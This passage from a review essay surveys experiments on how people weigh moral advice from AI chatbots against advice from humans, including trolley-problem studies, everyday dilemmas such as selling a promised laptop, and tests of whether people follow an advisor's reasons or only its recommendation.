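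Everett and colleagues make the same distinction for individuals, between trusting an advisor and being influenced by it. They describe a cross-cultural study, probably the same 12-country one, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones but revised their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either. Landes and colleagues likewise found that people were equally persuaded by advisors they trusted less.

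### Suspecting that an AI wrote something

Garcia and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, studied how people's guesses about whether a person or an AI wrote an answer relate to their agreement with it. Their 230 participants each read about 45 answers to moral and non-moral questions, some by people and some by GPT-3.5 models. For each answer, participants guessed the source, with a small payment for being right, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

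On average, participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, with effects ranging from about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations across non-moral questions, switch-type dilemmas and footbridge-type dilemmas. But in footbridge-type dilemmas, they agreed more with answers an AI had actually written, even though they tended to attribute the answers they liked to humans.

Garcia and colleagues did not assign anyone a belief about the source, so their experiment cannot show that believing an AI wrote an answer makes people reject it. People might instead decide that an answer they dislike must have come from a machine. The content of an answer could also cause both the disagreement and the belief that an AI wrote it. Words associated with costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", were correlated with disagreement. In one set of answers, which the researchers had edited to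 seem more human, similar words were also correlated with guessing that an AI was the author. People who dislike utilitarian arguments and expect AI to make them would produce this pattern even if they had no prejudice against AI itself.

Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 shorten one model's answers and add occasional typos. Participants then found the AI's answers harder to identify, but still agreed less with the ones they attributed to AI. They may have agreed less because they thought an answer came from AI, or attributed it to AI because they disagreed with it, and the result fits both explanations equally well. Meincke and colleagues assigned labels at random, so their smaller effect is better evidence that knowing the source matters. The study by Garcia and colleagues was also not preregistered, and they say that researchers should repeat it with newer models.

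Garcia and colleagues suggest that people favour humans, their own group, over machines. This could explain why Appiah's rating rose when readers knew he was human. But group loyalty can't explain every effect of an AI label, because the label is not always a disadvantage. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes studies in which people were more open to hearing an opposing policy position when they thought it came from an AI. They assumed that an AI doesn't intend to persuade, isn't inherently biased and has a great deal of information.

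People thus seem to infer several things from the label "AI". Someone about to hear an unwelcome political argument may take it to mean that nobody is trying to manipulate them, while someone facing a moral dilemma may take it to mean that the advisor doesn't understand what is at stake. The laptop seller might welcome an advisor with no interest in the $100 but doubt that it understands how an uncle feels about a broken promise.

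### Tone and the seriousness of the case

Even when people know the advisor is an AI, its manner can affect how they see it. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* that Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested this with 447 people in China. Each participant first chatted with a bot about stress for around six minutes. One version of the bot was warm, expressing care and using emojis, while the other was formal, efficient and logical. The bot then gave a scripted answer to a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person for the sake of others or refusing to cause it. Some dilemmas were matters of life and death, and others involved less serious harm.

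A warm manner alone did little to convince people that the bot had moral feelings, and a competent one did little to convince them that it could make deliberate moral choices. The effect of the bot's manner depended on the dilemma. In less serious dilemmas, participants tended to find the warm bot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at stake, they credited the competent bot with more moral agency and emotion, particularly if it recommended the utilitarian option. Zhang suggests that people want careful reasoning and accountability when a recommendation has grave consequences.

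Participants also saw slightly more moral emotion in a bot that accepted harm to one person to save more people than in one that refused, contrary to the image of utilitarian AI as a cold calculator. Zhang suggests they may have understood the answer as concern for everyone who would otherwise die. They may instead have already formed an impression of the bot during a six-minute conversation about their own stress, whereas the advisors in the British studies were unfamiliar to participants. The two sets of studies differ in too many other ways, including the country and the questions asked, to tell whether that conversation mattered. Most of the Chinese participants were also young, urban and well educated.

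Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, surveyed 758 people who imagined asking an LLM about dilemmas relevant to young adults. People who found LLMs more likeable or intelligent also tended to think them more capable of telling right from wrong, without necessarily thinking that they act independently. A survey cannot show which impression came first, since someone who already respects a chatbot's moral advice may like it more for that reason. But if a pleasant manner raises people's confidence in a chatbot's moral judgment, it would do so even if the advice were no better. Most everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop, are closer to the less serious cases in the Chinese experiment, where warmth helped most.

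### People who have already opened a chatbot

Label experiments recruit people whether or not they would ever ask an AI for moral advice, and the label may affect people who choose to use chatbots differently. Participants in the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues varied a good deal in how keen they were on AI. The statistical model's estimates imply that, before reading any advice, someone one standard deviation keener than average would choose the AI about 42% of the time, compared with 13% for someone one standard deviation less keen. If chatbot users come mainly from the keener group, the average penalty of seven percentage points may overstate the label's effect on them. The penalty could even be zero for people who regularly consult chatbots and larger for people who avoid them, but the researchers reported only the average effect.

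The alternative to AI is also different outside the laboratory. Meincke and colleagues offered a human expert, and Myers and Everett described their human advisors as experts. The laptop seller has no philosopher to consult and may be choosing between ChatGPT, a sister, and nobody. Someone who would rather ask Appiah than ChatGPT could still sensibly ask ChatGPT every day, because Appiah isn't available.

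Familiarity with AI tools also matters. Myers and Everett avoided presenting their AI as ChatGPT because they did not want participants to think too much about current tools. That makes their results more useful for understanding what people associate with artificial moral advisors in general, but less useful for predicting how someone will treat a product they already use. Regular users may have learned from experience to trust it more or less than they would if they knew only that it was an AI.

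These experiments apply more directly to people who receive AI advice without having asked for it. If the seller's sister pastes in a chatbot's answer as her own, the seller is in roughly the same position as the unlabelled group, and may take the answer more seriously than if the sister had disclosed its source. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people consider the arguments before learning who or what wrote them, though they warn that this raises questions about manipulation. People who ask a chatbot themselves already know the source. To find out how the label affects them, researchers would need to recruit regular users and compare how they respond to the same advice from their usual chatbot and from the people they would otherwise have asked.

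## How far one piece of AI advice moves a moral judgment

People who trust AI advisors less than human ones may still follow an AI's advice. To measure how much advice changes moral judgments, researchers show participants one short piece of advice and then ask them to judge a case. The advice usually changes a minority of judgments, and studies that compare AI advice with human advice mostly find no clear difference in effect.

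### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

The first experiment of this kind with ChatGPT took place in December 2022, three weeks after the chatbot's release. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) first asked it repeatedly, in different wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, with no apparent pattern. They kept six of the answers, three for the sacrifice and three against.

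They then recruited 1,851 people in the United States. Each person read one of these answers and then judged either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, described as a chatbot that uses deep learning to talk like a human. Others read the same words attributed to a "moral advisor".

In both dilemmas, participants were more likely to find the sacrifice right if the advice had favoured it. Ostermaier said the advice had more influence in the footbridge dilemma (Jørgensen, 2023, *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*). Most people who read an argument against pushing the man thought pushing him was wrong, and most who read an argument in favour thought it was right. Since people usually reject pushing the man, the argument in favour probably changed many minds.

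Telling participants that the advice came from ChatGPT, rather than attributing it to a moral advisor, did not clearly reduce its influence. The study found no sign of a difference in the switch dilemma (p = 0.622). In the footbridge dilemma, the advice seems to have had somewhat less influence when attributed to ChatGPT, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Krügel and colleagues describe the influence as almost the same, though disclosure may have had some effect in the footbridge dilemma.

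These results cover only 767 participants, the 41% who could afterwards say both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who barely read the advice are unlikely to follow it, so the effect on everyone recruited was probably smaller. The exclusions could also have distorted the comparison between labels if one advisor was easier to remember than the other. Because everyone received advice, the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from arguments for the sacrifice and how much from arguments against it.

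Ostermaier told Jørgensen that people who consult such an advisor could just as well toss a coin. The 2022 version of ChatGPT is out of date, so its inconsistency is weak evidence about current models. The participants' response depends less on that version, because each of them saw only one answer and could not know that ChatGPT had also argued the opposite.

### Noticing the influence

When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. All of them may have been right. If the advice changed only the other 20% of judgments, groups who read opposite advice could still have differed by up to 40 percentage points.

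Better evidence comes from the judgments that participants said they would have made without the advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held much the same views before reading it. Suppose half of each group would have approved of pushing the man, and advice moves approval to 60% in one group and 40% in the other. If people could tell how the advice had affected them, about half of each group would say they would have approved on their own. In the experiment, the judgments people said they would have made alone still leaned towards whichever advice they had read, in both dilemmas and under both labels, with p-values below 0.01.

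Participants thought other people were easier to influence than they were. Only 67% believed that the others would have judged the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

The usual interpretation is that people adopted the advice and then mistook it for their own view. Some may instead have known that the advice changed their minds but not wanted to admit it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, users' own reports are weak evidence of how much a chatbot influenced them.

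### An algorithm trained on criminals' judgments

The same researchers had earlier tested whether people care how an AI advisor learned to judge. For *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021) asked participants in March 2021 to choose between a friend and a stranger. In one case, a recruiter thinks the stranger is better suited to a job but feels an obligation to the friend. In the others, a prosecutor decides whose firm to raid, and a waiting-list manager decides who gets the next place for a kidney. An advisor said that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable.

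In the first of three experiments, the advisor was either an impartial person or an algorithm that imitated the judgments of impartial people. The 633 participants included in the analysis rated their preference from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger). Approval from the human advisor moved the average 16 points towards the friend, and approval from the algorithm moved it 13 points. The difference could easily be chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the two advisors had equal influence. The data are consistent with the algorithm having anywhere from 13 points less influence than the human to 7 points more.

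Participants in the second experiment learned that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice was based on, and followed it anyway. In the third, some participants received advice from an algorithm that they learned imitated convicted criminals, while others received advice from a convict. Participants disregarded the convict's advice, but the algorithm's advice still influenced them.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much, but the results have more charitable explanations. Participants may have suspected that a convict would deliberately mislead them, which an algorithm has no motive to do. As the researchers acknowledge, criminals also often know what is right but do something else, so an algorithm that copied their judgments might still give decent advice. But if participants ignored the convict because they thought criminals judge badly, they had the same reason to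 ignore the algorithm.

### Advice before a decision

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a University of Regensburg dissertation, extended this work to more dilemmas in four studies with 2,579 participants in total. ChatGPT wrote each piece of advice, which was a few sentences long, and Wolff labelled it as coming from an AI or a human. Two of the studies included a group that received no advice, as a baseline for measuring the effect of each kind of advice.

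The first study recruited 1,168 people, mostly students, and used nine dilemmas. Four ask whether to kill one person to save others, two concern donating to charity and cheating on taxes, and three are practical choices, such as whether to take a train or a less reliable bus to a meeting. The dissertation's abstract calls all nine sacrificial, but only the four about killing fit that description. Wolff dropped one practical case, about buying a computer, because more than 90% of participants gave the same answer.

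Deontological advice shifted participants' choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. Wolff's regression estimates imply that a typical participant would choose the deontological option about 42% of the time without advice, 56% after deontological advice from the AI, and 57% after deontological advice from a human expert. After utilitarian advice, the figures were 42% with the AI and 44% with the human expert, neither clearly different from no advice.

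This result is less informative about the two moral theories than it seems. The "deontological" advice about the meeting was to take the train because one has a duty to be punctual. The "utilitarian" advice about the charity was to keep the money for one's own needs, although a utilitarian would normally favour giving it to people who need it more, for medical care. The result also conflicts with the footbridge study by Krügel and colleagues, where a utilitarian argument seems to have persuaded many people. The failure of utilitarian advice in Wolff's study may therefore have much to do with the particular cases and arguments used.

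Wolff's second study had 754 participants and used 20 everyday dilemmas, which are closer to the laptop case. Half of the dilemmas involved someone close and half a stranger. Selfish and altruistic advice both had an effect. Without advice, a typical participant would choose the selfish option about 37% of the time. Selfish advice from the AI raised this to about 50%, and altruistic advice lowered it to 31%. With human advice, which Wolff presented as the majority view in a survey, the figures were 47% for selfish advice and 27% for altruistic advice.

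Compared with no advice, the AI's selfish advice changed about twice as many decisions as its altruistic advice. Wolff concludes that altruistic advice is more persuasive, partly because participants' decisions matched it more often, but most participants would have chosen the altruistic option without advice. A chatbot that told the laptop seller to take the extra $100 might therefore be at least as influential as one that argued for keeping the promise to the uncle.

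When a dilemma involved a stranger, people were more likely to follow altruistic advice from humans than from AI. Wolff had expected a human advantage in dilemmas about people close to the participant, but did not find one there. Wolff did not check in either of these studies whether participants had noticed who was advising them. If many had not, a real difference between AI and human advisors would have looked smaller.

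The third study did check, and excluded people who got it wrong. The remaining 361 participants received advice from both an AI and a human on each of four dilemmas. When the two advisors agreed, opposite joint recommendations produced ratings about 24 points apart on a 100-point scale in sacrificial dilemmas and 26 points apart in everyday ones. When the advisors disagreed, participants sided with the AI 48% of the time and with the human 47%, and chose the exact midpoint in the remaining cases.

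The human advisor in that study was a stranger represented by a photograph. In the sacrificial dilemmas, participants were less likely to side with the AI when they felt the human advisor resembled them. A sister who knows the uncle might therefore carry more weight against a chatbot than Wolff's strangers did.

### Advice after a decision

People often have a view before they consult anyone. In Wolff's fourth study, 356 participants made a decision, read two sentences of advice for or against it, and then said whether they would decide the same way again. Advice from an AI against their decision led them to reverse it 13% of the time, compared with 17% for advice from a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

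Some decisions were much easier to reverse than others:

| First decision | Reversed after opposing advice |
|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge | 10 of 31 (32%) |
| Refuse to push him | 5 of 103 (5%) |
| Selfish choice in an everyday dilemma | 31 of 105 (30%) |
| Altruistic choice in an everyday dilemma | 20 of 187 (11%) |

Wolff suggests that altruistic and deontological advice gives people a socially approved reason to change their minds, while opposite advice threatens their self-image as good people. Alternatively, people who answer carelessly may be overrepresented among those who make the less popular choice, and may change their answers more readily. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the results for the everyday dilemmas, because only an estimated 7% of participants who made a selfish choice abandoned it when the advice agreed with them.

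Wolff also reports that people who kept their decision still moved towards the advice on a sliding scale. The evidence does not establish this, because participants used the scale only after reading the advice. People who received selfish advice against their decision had all chosen the altruistic option, and people who received altruistic advice against theirs had all chosen the selfish one, so the two groups' ratings would have differed even if the advice had no effect.

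Tamura and colleagues used a more forceful challenge in Japan and found that participants reversed their judgments more often. They tested 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Participants judged both trolley dilemmas and rated their confidence. For each dilemma, an experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing a counterargument. Participants read the counterargument aloud and judged the case again. GPT-4o had generated the counterarguments in autumn 2024, and each one attacked the participant's judgment from five perspectives.

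| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The age difference in reversals was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). But in the switch dilemma, older adults moved significantly further along the six-point scale than younger adults, even though they had started out more confident. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed had lower scores on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who did not. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older adults used the counterargument to save mental effort.

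Familiarity with chatbots could also explain the age difference. About 84% of the younger adults had used an LLM before, compared with 12% of the older ones. Prior use did not predict reversals once the researchers accounted for age and other factors, but the groups overlapped so little in prior use that its effect is hard to separate from that of age. General trust in AI did not predict reversals either.

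A more serious limitation is that no participants received a counterargument from a human or were simply asked to think again. Some people change their answers when asked twice, and more might do so with an experimenter beside them and a list of objections to read aloud. The reversal rates therefore measure the effect of the whole procedure, and ChatGPT's share of that effect is unknown. The study was also not preregistered, and its authors treat their tests as exploratory.

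### Which judgments move most

In the table below, a gap is the difference between groups who read opposite advice. A gap of 19 percentage points means at least 19 people in 100 would have decided differently if they had read the other advice. Reversals are the share of people who changed their decision after advice that opposed it.

| Experiment | Kind of case | Measure | AI advice | Human advice |
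|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues (impartial advisors) | Friend or stranger | Gap | 14 points | 20 points |
| Wolff, first study | Mixed, half of them sacrificial | Gap | 14 points | 12 points |
| Wolff, second study | Everyday | Gap | 19 points | 20 points |
| Wolff, fourth study | Sacrificial | Reversals | 10% | 14% |
| Wolff, fourth study | Everyday | Reversals | 16% | 19% |
| Tamura and colleagues | Switch | Reversals | 32% | Not tested |
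| Tamura and colleagues | Footbridge | Reversals | 37% | Not tested |

Human advice moved judgments slightly more than AI advice in four of the five rows that allow a comparison. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but together they are consistent with a small human advantage that single studies are too imprecise to detect. All the experiments measured judgments within minutes of the advice, so they don't show whether the changes last.

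In Wolff's studies, everyday judgments moved somewhat more than sacrificial ones. The footbridge dilemma produced the largest effect for Krügel and colleagues, but in Wolff's fourth study almost nobody who had refused to push the man changed their mind. Prior commitment to an answer doesn't fully explain this difference, because the participants in Japan had also committed to one. Of the 95 people there who at first rejected pushing the man, the total number of reversals implies that at least 13 came to accept it. The longer counterarguments may explain the difference, but none of these studies varied the length of the advice.

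How sure people are may matter more than the type of dilemma. Ostermaier told Jørgensen he suspected that ChatGPT has more influence on people who are uncertain what to do. Tamura and colleagues' results support this. In both dilemmas, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, and in the switch case lower confidence also predicted reversals. Wolff's first study found no such pattern, but it grouped the dilemmas by their intended difficulty and did not test whether participants' own difficulty ratings predicted whether they followed the advice.

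If uncertain people are easier to sway, these experiments may understate a chatbot's influence on its users. The participants had not asked for advice, and many already had a firm view. A laptop seller who is torn between the uncle and the $100 is more likely to consult a chatbot than one who is sure they should keep their promise, and is probably easier to sway.

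## Whether people follow the reasons or only the recommendation

People who change their judgment after advice may be deferring to the advisor, responding to the reasons, or both. To tell these apart, researchers change one part of the advice and see whether people still follow it.

Researchers can test whether people follow the reasons or only the recommendation by keeping the text the same and changing its stated author. If people defer to advisors they trust, the same words should have more influence when attributed to a more trusted source, whereas the author should matter little to people who weigh the reasons. Researchers can also keep the advisor and the recommendation the same and change the arguments. People who weigh reasons should respond more to good arguments than to none, while people who defer should respond equally to both.

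Both tests can mislead. A well-argued answer can make its author seem competent, so it might persuade people who never judged the arguments. And someone who receives only a recommendation may think of good reasons for it on their own.

### Recommendations with and without an argument

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl combined both tests in *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants judged the footbridge dilemma after reading advice for or against pushing the man. Some read only a recommendation, while others also read a short argument for it. The researchers credited the advice either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. They ran the experiment in May 2023 with answers that a very early version of ChatGPT had written in December 2022.

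Participants did not accept the advice more readily when it came with an argument. This was also true of advice credited to the moral advisor, so the explanation probably isn't specific to chatbots.

The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit from arguments than against a small one. The experiment had eight groups, each with about 159 people if they were equal in size, and could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The working paper's title was *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, but the published title is more cautious, saying only that the advice "can still influence" judgments.

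Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy escape from a moral dilemma. A person who is asked whether to push a man off a bridge has two terrible options, and a recommendation lets them stop deliberating. If they want relief, a recommendation without reasons provides it as well as one with reasons. On this view, chatbots make an existing temptation easier to give in to because they offer advice on almost anything.

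Relief could also explain why people in the study by Tamura and colleagues were more likely to reverse their judgment if they had found the dilemma difficult. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2021 experiments by Krügel and colleagues disregarded a convict's advice, even though following it would have ended their deliberation just as well.

An older study, Zhang's *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023), found a similar pattern on questions that have correct answers. In it, 118 students answered multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, saw advice from a GPT model, and could then revise their answers. Adding a written justification did not significantly change how much weight they gave the advice, and neither did labeling the advisor an "expert" instead of an "AI chatbot". People's indifference to an advisor's arguments may therefore have little to do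 with whether the question is a moral one.

### A philosopher, a good chatbot and a bad one

Landes and colleagues ran three studies on everyday dilemmas with participants in Britain. In the first, 189 people read six dilemmas, including the laptop case. Each came with four sentences of advice that were either all selfish or all altruistic. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought the author was Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale.

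People who read altruistic advice gave answers that were roughly 13 to 15 points more altruistic, and the author's identity made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable and, when the advice was altruistic, more trustworthy.

This is weaker evidence against deference than it looks. The published estimates imply that the influence of the two advisors could have differed by up to 13 points, nearly as much as the effect of the advice itself. Participants also trusted the two advisors about equally when the advice was selfish, so in those groups there was little difference in trust to affect their judgments.

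The second study created a much larger difference between advisors. Its 490 participants first judged either the laptop case or one about a used car. They then had three exchanges with an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave some participants useful advice and others advice that only looked useful. When a participant in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants.

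AdviceAI then gave every participant a sensible paragraph about the dilemma they had judged at the start, and they judged it again. On a scale from −50 to 50, those who had seen the nonsense had rated the quality of its earlier advice at −33, compared with 38 for the useful version. It made no clear difference to the chatbot's influence:

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Average move after altruistic advice | Average move after selfish advice |
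|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points towards the altruistic option | 18 points towards the selfish option |
| Nonsense | 11 points towards the altruistic option | 18 points towards the selfish option |

These averages are calculated from the paper's regression estimates. If anything, the chatbot that had talked nonsense was slightly more persuasive. The effects of opposite advice differed by 24 points, and given the margin of error, the nonsense is unlikely to have reduced that difference by more than about 5 points. This is much stronger evidence than the first study provided that people do not base their response on an advisor's reputation.

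This result may not apply to every chatbot, though. The researchers told participants they were helping test and tune an experimental system, and people may expect a prototype to be erratic and judge each answer separately. One sensible answer also restored much of AdviceAI's reputation. After the final advice, participants who had seen the nonsense rated its quality at about zero. The researchers had also chosen the two dilemmas because GPT-4o's advice had shifted judgments on them in the first study, so the effect may differ in size for everyday dilemmas.

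### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

If an advisor's reputation doesn't matter, people might be responding to its arguments. Landes and colleagues tested this in their third study, with 663 people. All of them talked to the useful version of AdviceAI, which recommended the selfish option, and only the support for that recommendation varied.

One group read the same selfish advice as in the earlier studies. In the laptop scenario, they read that the $300 offer was a fair market opportunity and that the extra $100 could pay for education or new technology. Another group read a blunt recommendation to sell for more money, followed by a neutral retelling of the situation to match the other texts in length. A third group read that laptops can become sentient and may feel unappreciated if they sell for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

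| Support for the selfish recommendation | Average change on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary arguments | About 10 points towards the advice |
| No arguments | 6.94 points towards the advice |
| Absurd arguments | 6.93 points away from the advice |

The paper does not give the figure for ordinary arguments, but it can be calculated from the averages for the two groups combined. The difference between ordinary arguments and none was not statistically significant, while the difference between absurd arguments and none was large and clear.

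Participants' own accounts did not match this pattern. Those who had read the ordinary arguments were more likely to say that AdviceAI had given good reasons and that those reasons had made them rethink. Participants also tended to deny that the recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer, even though people who received little besides the recommendation had moved towards it.

### The "seems good enough" account

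Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot one answer at a time. Readers check the advice for obvious mistakes or absurdities. If they find none, they move towards the recommendation without working out whether the arguments support it. The researchers call this a "seems good enough" heuristic, a rule of thumb that saves mental effort. They compare it to how many people use computer code from an LLM, checking only that it won't obviously fail before trying it.

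This would explain all three studies. The chatbot's past nonsense didn't matter because its final answer passed the check. Ordinary arguments added little because the bare recommendation had already passed, whereas the argument about sentient laptops failed. Tamura and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the same heuristic could explain why about as many of their participants reversed their judgment in the footbridge dilemma as in the switch dilemma.

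The account also predicts that ordinary users will notice glaring errors but miss important omissions, because an omission leaves nothing odd on the page. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides relevant evidence. The researchers showed each of 800 people one moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. In most cases, they had planted an error in the reasoning.

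| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Most participants missed the omissions, and agreement with the verdict barely fell. Contradictions and inventions were easier to spot and reduced agreement more. A confident tone made participants less likely to report errors but didn't change how much they agreed with the verdict.

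People might notice even fewer errors in everyday use, because the researchers asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error before asking whether they agreed. However, the researchers did not record what participants thought before seeing the verdict. Some may have already agreed with it and seen no reason to examine the argument, which isn't deference. The results therefore support the claim that readers check for obvious flaws, but are weaker evidence on whether the verdict then changes their minds.

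For the laptop seller, an omission may be the most dangerous flaw. If a chatbot argued for selling online and never mentioned that the uncle had already thrown out his old computer, its argument would probably pass the check, and the seller would have to notice that the most important fact was missing.

### How much the third study proves

The third study is the main evidence that people follow the recommendation and not the reasons. Its central finding is that the effects of ordinary arguments and no arguments did not differ significantly, but this does not prove that the two were equally persuasive. The estimated effects were about 10 points with arguments and 7 points without, and the reported statistics imply that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point in favour of no arguments to 7 points in favour of arguments. At the upper end, arguments would double the effect of the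 bare recommendation. The same selfish text had moved people 18 points in the second study, so results also vary a good deal between experiments.

The "good" arguments may not have been very good either. Participants in the first study rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100, averaged over six dilemmas, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Someone who weighed the case for selling online and found it weak would not change their view much, and so would look the same in the data as someone who ignored the reasons. A fairer test would use arguments that readers find convincing, and the altruistic advice was the obvious candidate.

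Landes and colleagues used only selfish advice because it had produced larger effects in the second study. Such advice may depend less on its arguments than advice to give up an extra $100 would. The appeal of the money is obvious, and a seller who already wants it may be looking only for permission to take it.

Participants who received no arguments could also supply their own. The neutral retelling included the uncle's $200 and the website's $300, which is most of the case for selling online. A participant might have wondered why the chatbot made its recommendation, compared the two prices and agreed. The chatbot would have prompted the change of mind, but the final judgment would rest on the participant's own reasoning rather than the chatbot's word.

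A group that read the retelling without any recommendation would have helped to settle this. If seeing the two prices again would by itself have moved people 7 points towards the money, the recommendation had no effect. But if a second look would have moved them 3 points towards keeping the promise, the recommendation moved them about 10 points towards the money, and the absurd arguments moved them only 4 points towards the promise. In the second study, people who received altruistic advice moved towards the altruistic option, which offers some reassurance that being asked twice doesn't automatically make people more selfish. However, those participants had read arguments, not a neutral retelling.

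The reaction to the absurd advice is hard to interpret for the same reason. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that the advice would push people the other way, and they advise caution about this result. If participants had simply dismissed the advice, their judgments should not have changed. They may have concluded that the case for selling online must be weak if this was the best argument for it. If so, they were judging the quality of the reasons rather than blindly following a recommendation.

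The study still makes it likely that some people defer to some extent. Participants shifted clearly toward a recommendation that came without arguments, and it is somewhat hard to attribute the whole shift to reasons they thought of themselves. The study does not show that reasons are irrelevant.

### When an explanation made a difference

A Russian experiment found that explanations mattered a good deal. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often went along with a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer. The 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, mostly variations on the trolley problem. In 12 of them, the advisors gave answers that the researchers expected most participants to reject.

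One group of participants joined a video call with six actors and heard four of them give the same answer before answering themselves. Another group heard an answer from a recorded robotic voice that they thought was an AI. A third group heard the supposed AI's answer with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The remaining participants answered without any influence.

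By the researchers' measure, the AI with explanations influenced people about as much as the human majority did (a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, p = 0.60). The AI without explanations had much less influence (about 0.8 standard deviations less). Each group had only around 40 people, so the similarity between the AI with explanations and the human majority is uncertain, but the effect of adding an explanation is fairly large.

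Participants also answered each question twice, once aloud and once on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's explanations. Many people apparently went along with the majority in public without changing their minds. Those who followed the AI when it explained its answers mostly gave the same answers in writing, perhaps because they had no group to please.

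However, the paper has a serious weakness. It measures conformity by how close participants' answers were to a set of reference answers, which it says came from the uninfluenced group. Closeness to those answers would normally suggest resistance to the advisor, yet the researchers treat it as conformity. The paper also describes the advisors' scripted answers as deontological in one place but suggests elsewhere that they favoured saving the larger number. The researchers may have measured conformity correctly and described it badly, but until somebody clears this up or repeats the experiment, the result deserves less weight than the British ones.

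Even if the result holds, it does not show that people weighed the AI's reasons. In interviews afterwards, one participant recalled thinking an act was categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position. This participant seems to have responded to a reason. Another was impressed that the AI "probably has all these moral norms uploaded into him", which sounds like deference to an expert. Participants who heard no explanations were more dismissive, and some assumed that the AI was not yet fully trained. The explanations may therefore have worked partly by making the AI seem knowledgeable.

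### Choosing an advisor for its reasons

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, by Park and colleagues, participants' favourite advisor used their own values to argue for the opposite decision. This seems at first to conflict with the British findings. In one dilemma, the user has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. If the user values friendship above achievement, this advisor would recommend staying at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

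There is little real conflict. The other two advisors both recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, but only one gave reasons that matched those values. Participants chose the two almost equally often, so the reasons made no detectable difference when the recommendation fit their values.

Participants may have liked the most popular advisor because it argued for the other side, rather than because of its reasons. To test this, the researchers would have needed a fourth advisor that recommended the opposite decision for reasons the participant did not share. They had written such replies but did not show them to each participant alongside the other three.

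The preference also weakened when participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing what the advisors would say. Choices shifted by about 13 percentage points from the advisor that shared only their values towards the one that shared both their values and their decision. People may enjoy reading a sympathetic case for the other side but still prefer a more predictable advisor when they need to rely on one. Participants could also refuse all the advisors at this stage, which may explain part of the shift.

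### What might reconcile the findings

Park and colleagues asked people which advisor they would want, while Landes and colleagues measured how far people moved towards an advisor's recommendation. Reasons could therefore affect which advisor people choose but add little to the effect of its advice. This fits the third British study, in which participants thought better of AdviceAI when it gave ordinary arguments but did not move significantly further towards its recommendation.

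That would not explain the Russian result, which also concerned people's judgments. The "seems good enough" account might explain it if a recommendation can itself make people suspicious. The suggestion to sell a laptop for $300 instead of $200 was unsurprising, and the British participants had just received three useful answers from the same chatbot. The Russian participants heard an unfamiliar robotic voice give a dozen answers that the researchers had chosen to go against most people's moral views. Without an explanation, they could easily have concluded that the advisor was malfunctioning. A sentence about minimising harm may have been enough to make the same answers seem well thought out.

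On this reading, reasons matter most when a recommendation would otherwise look wrong, and less when it already seems acceptable. *Justification optional* is evidence against this, because adding an argument did not make people more willing to accept the advice, even though most people reject pushing the man off the footbridge. Perhaps people tolerate one surprising answer but not twelve. An explanation that can be made to fit every result afterward needs its own test, such as an experiment that varies how surprising the recommendation is and whether it comes with an argument.

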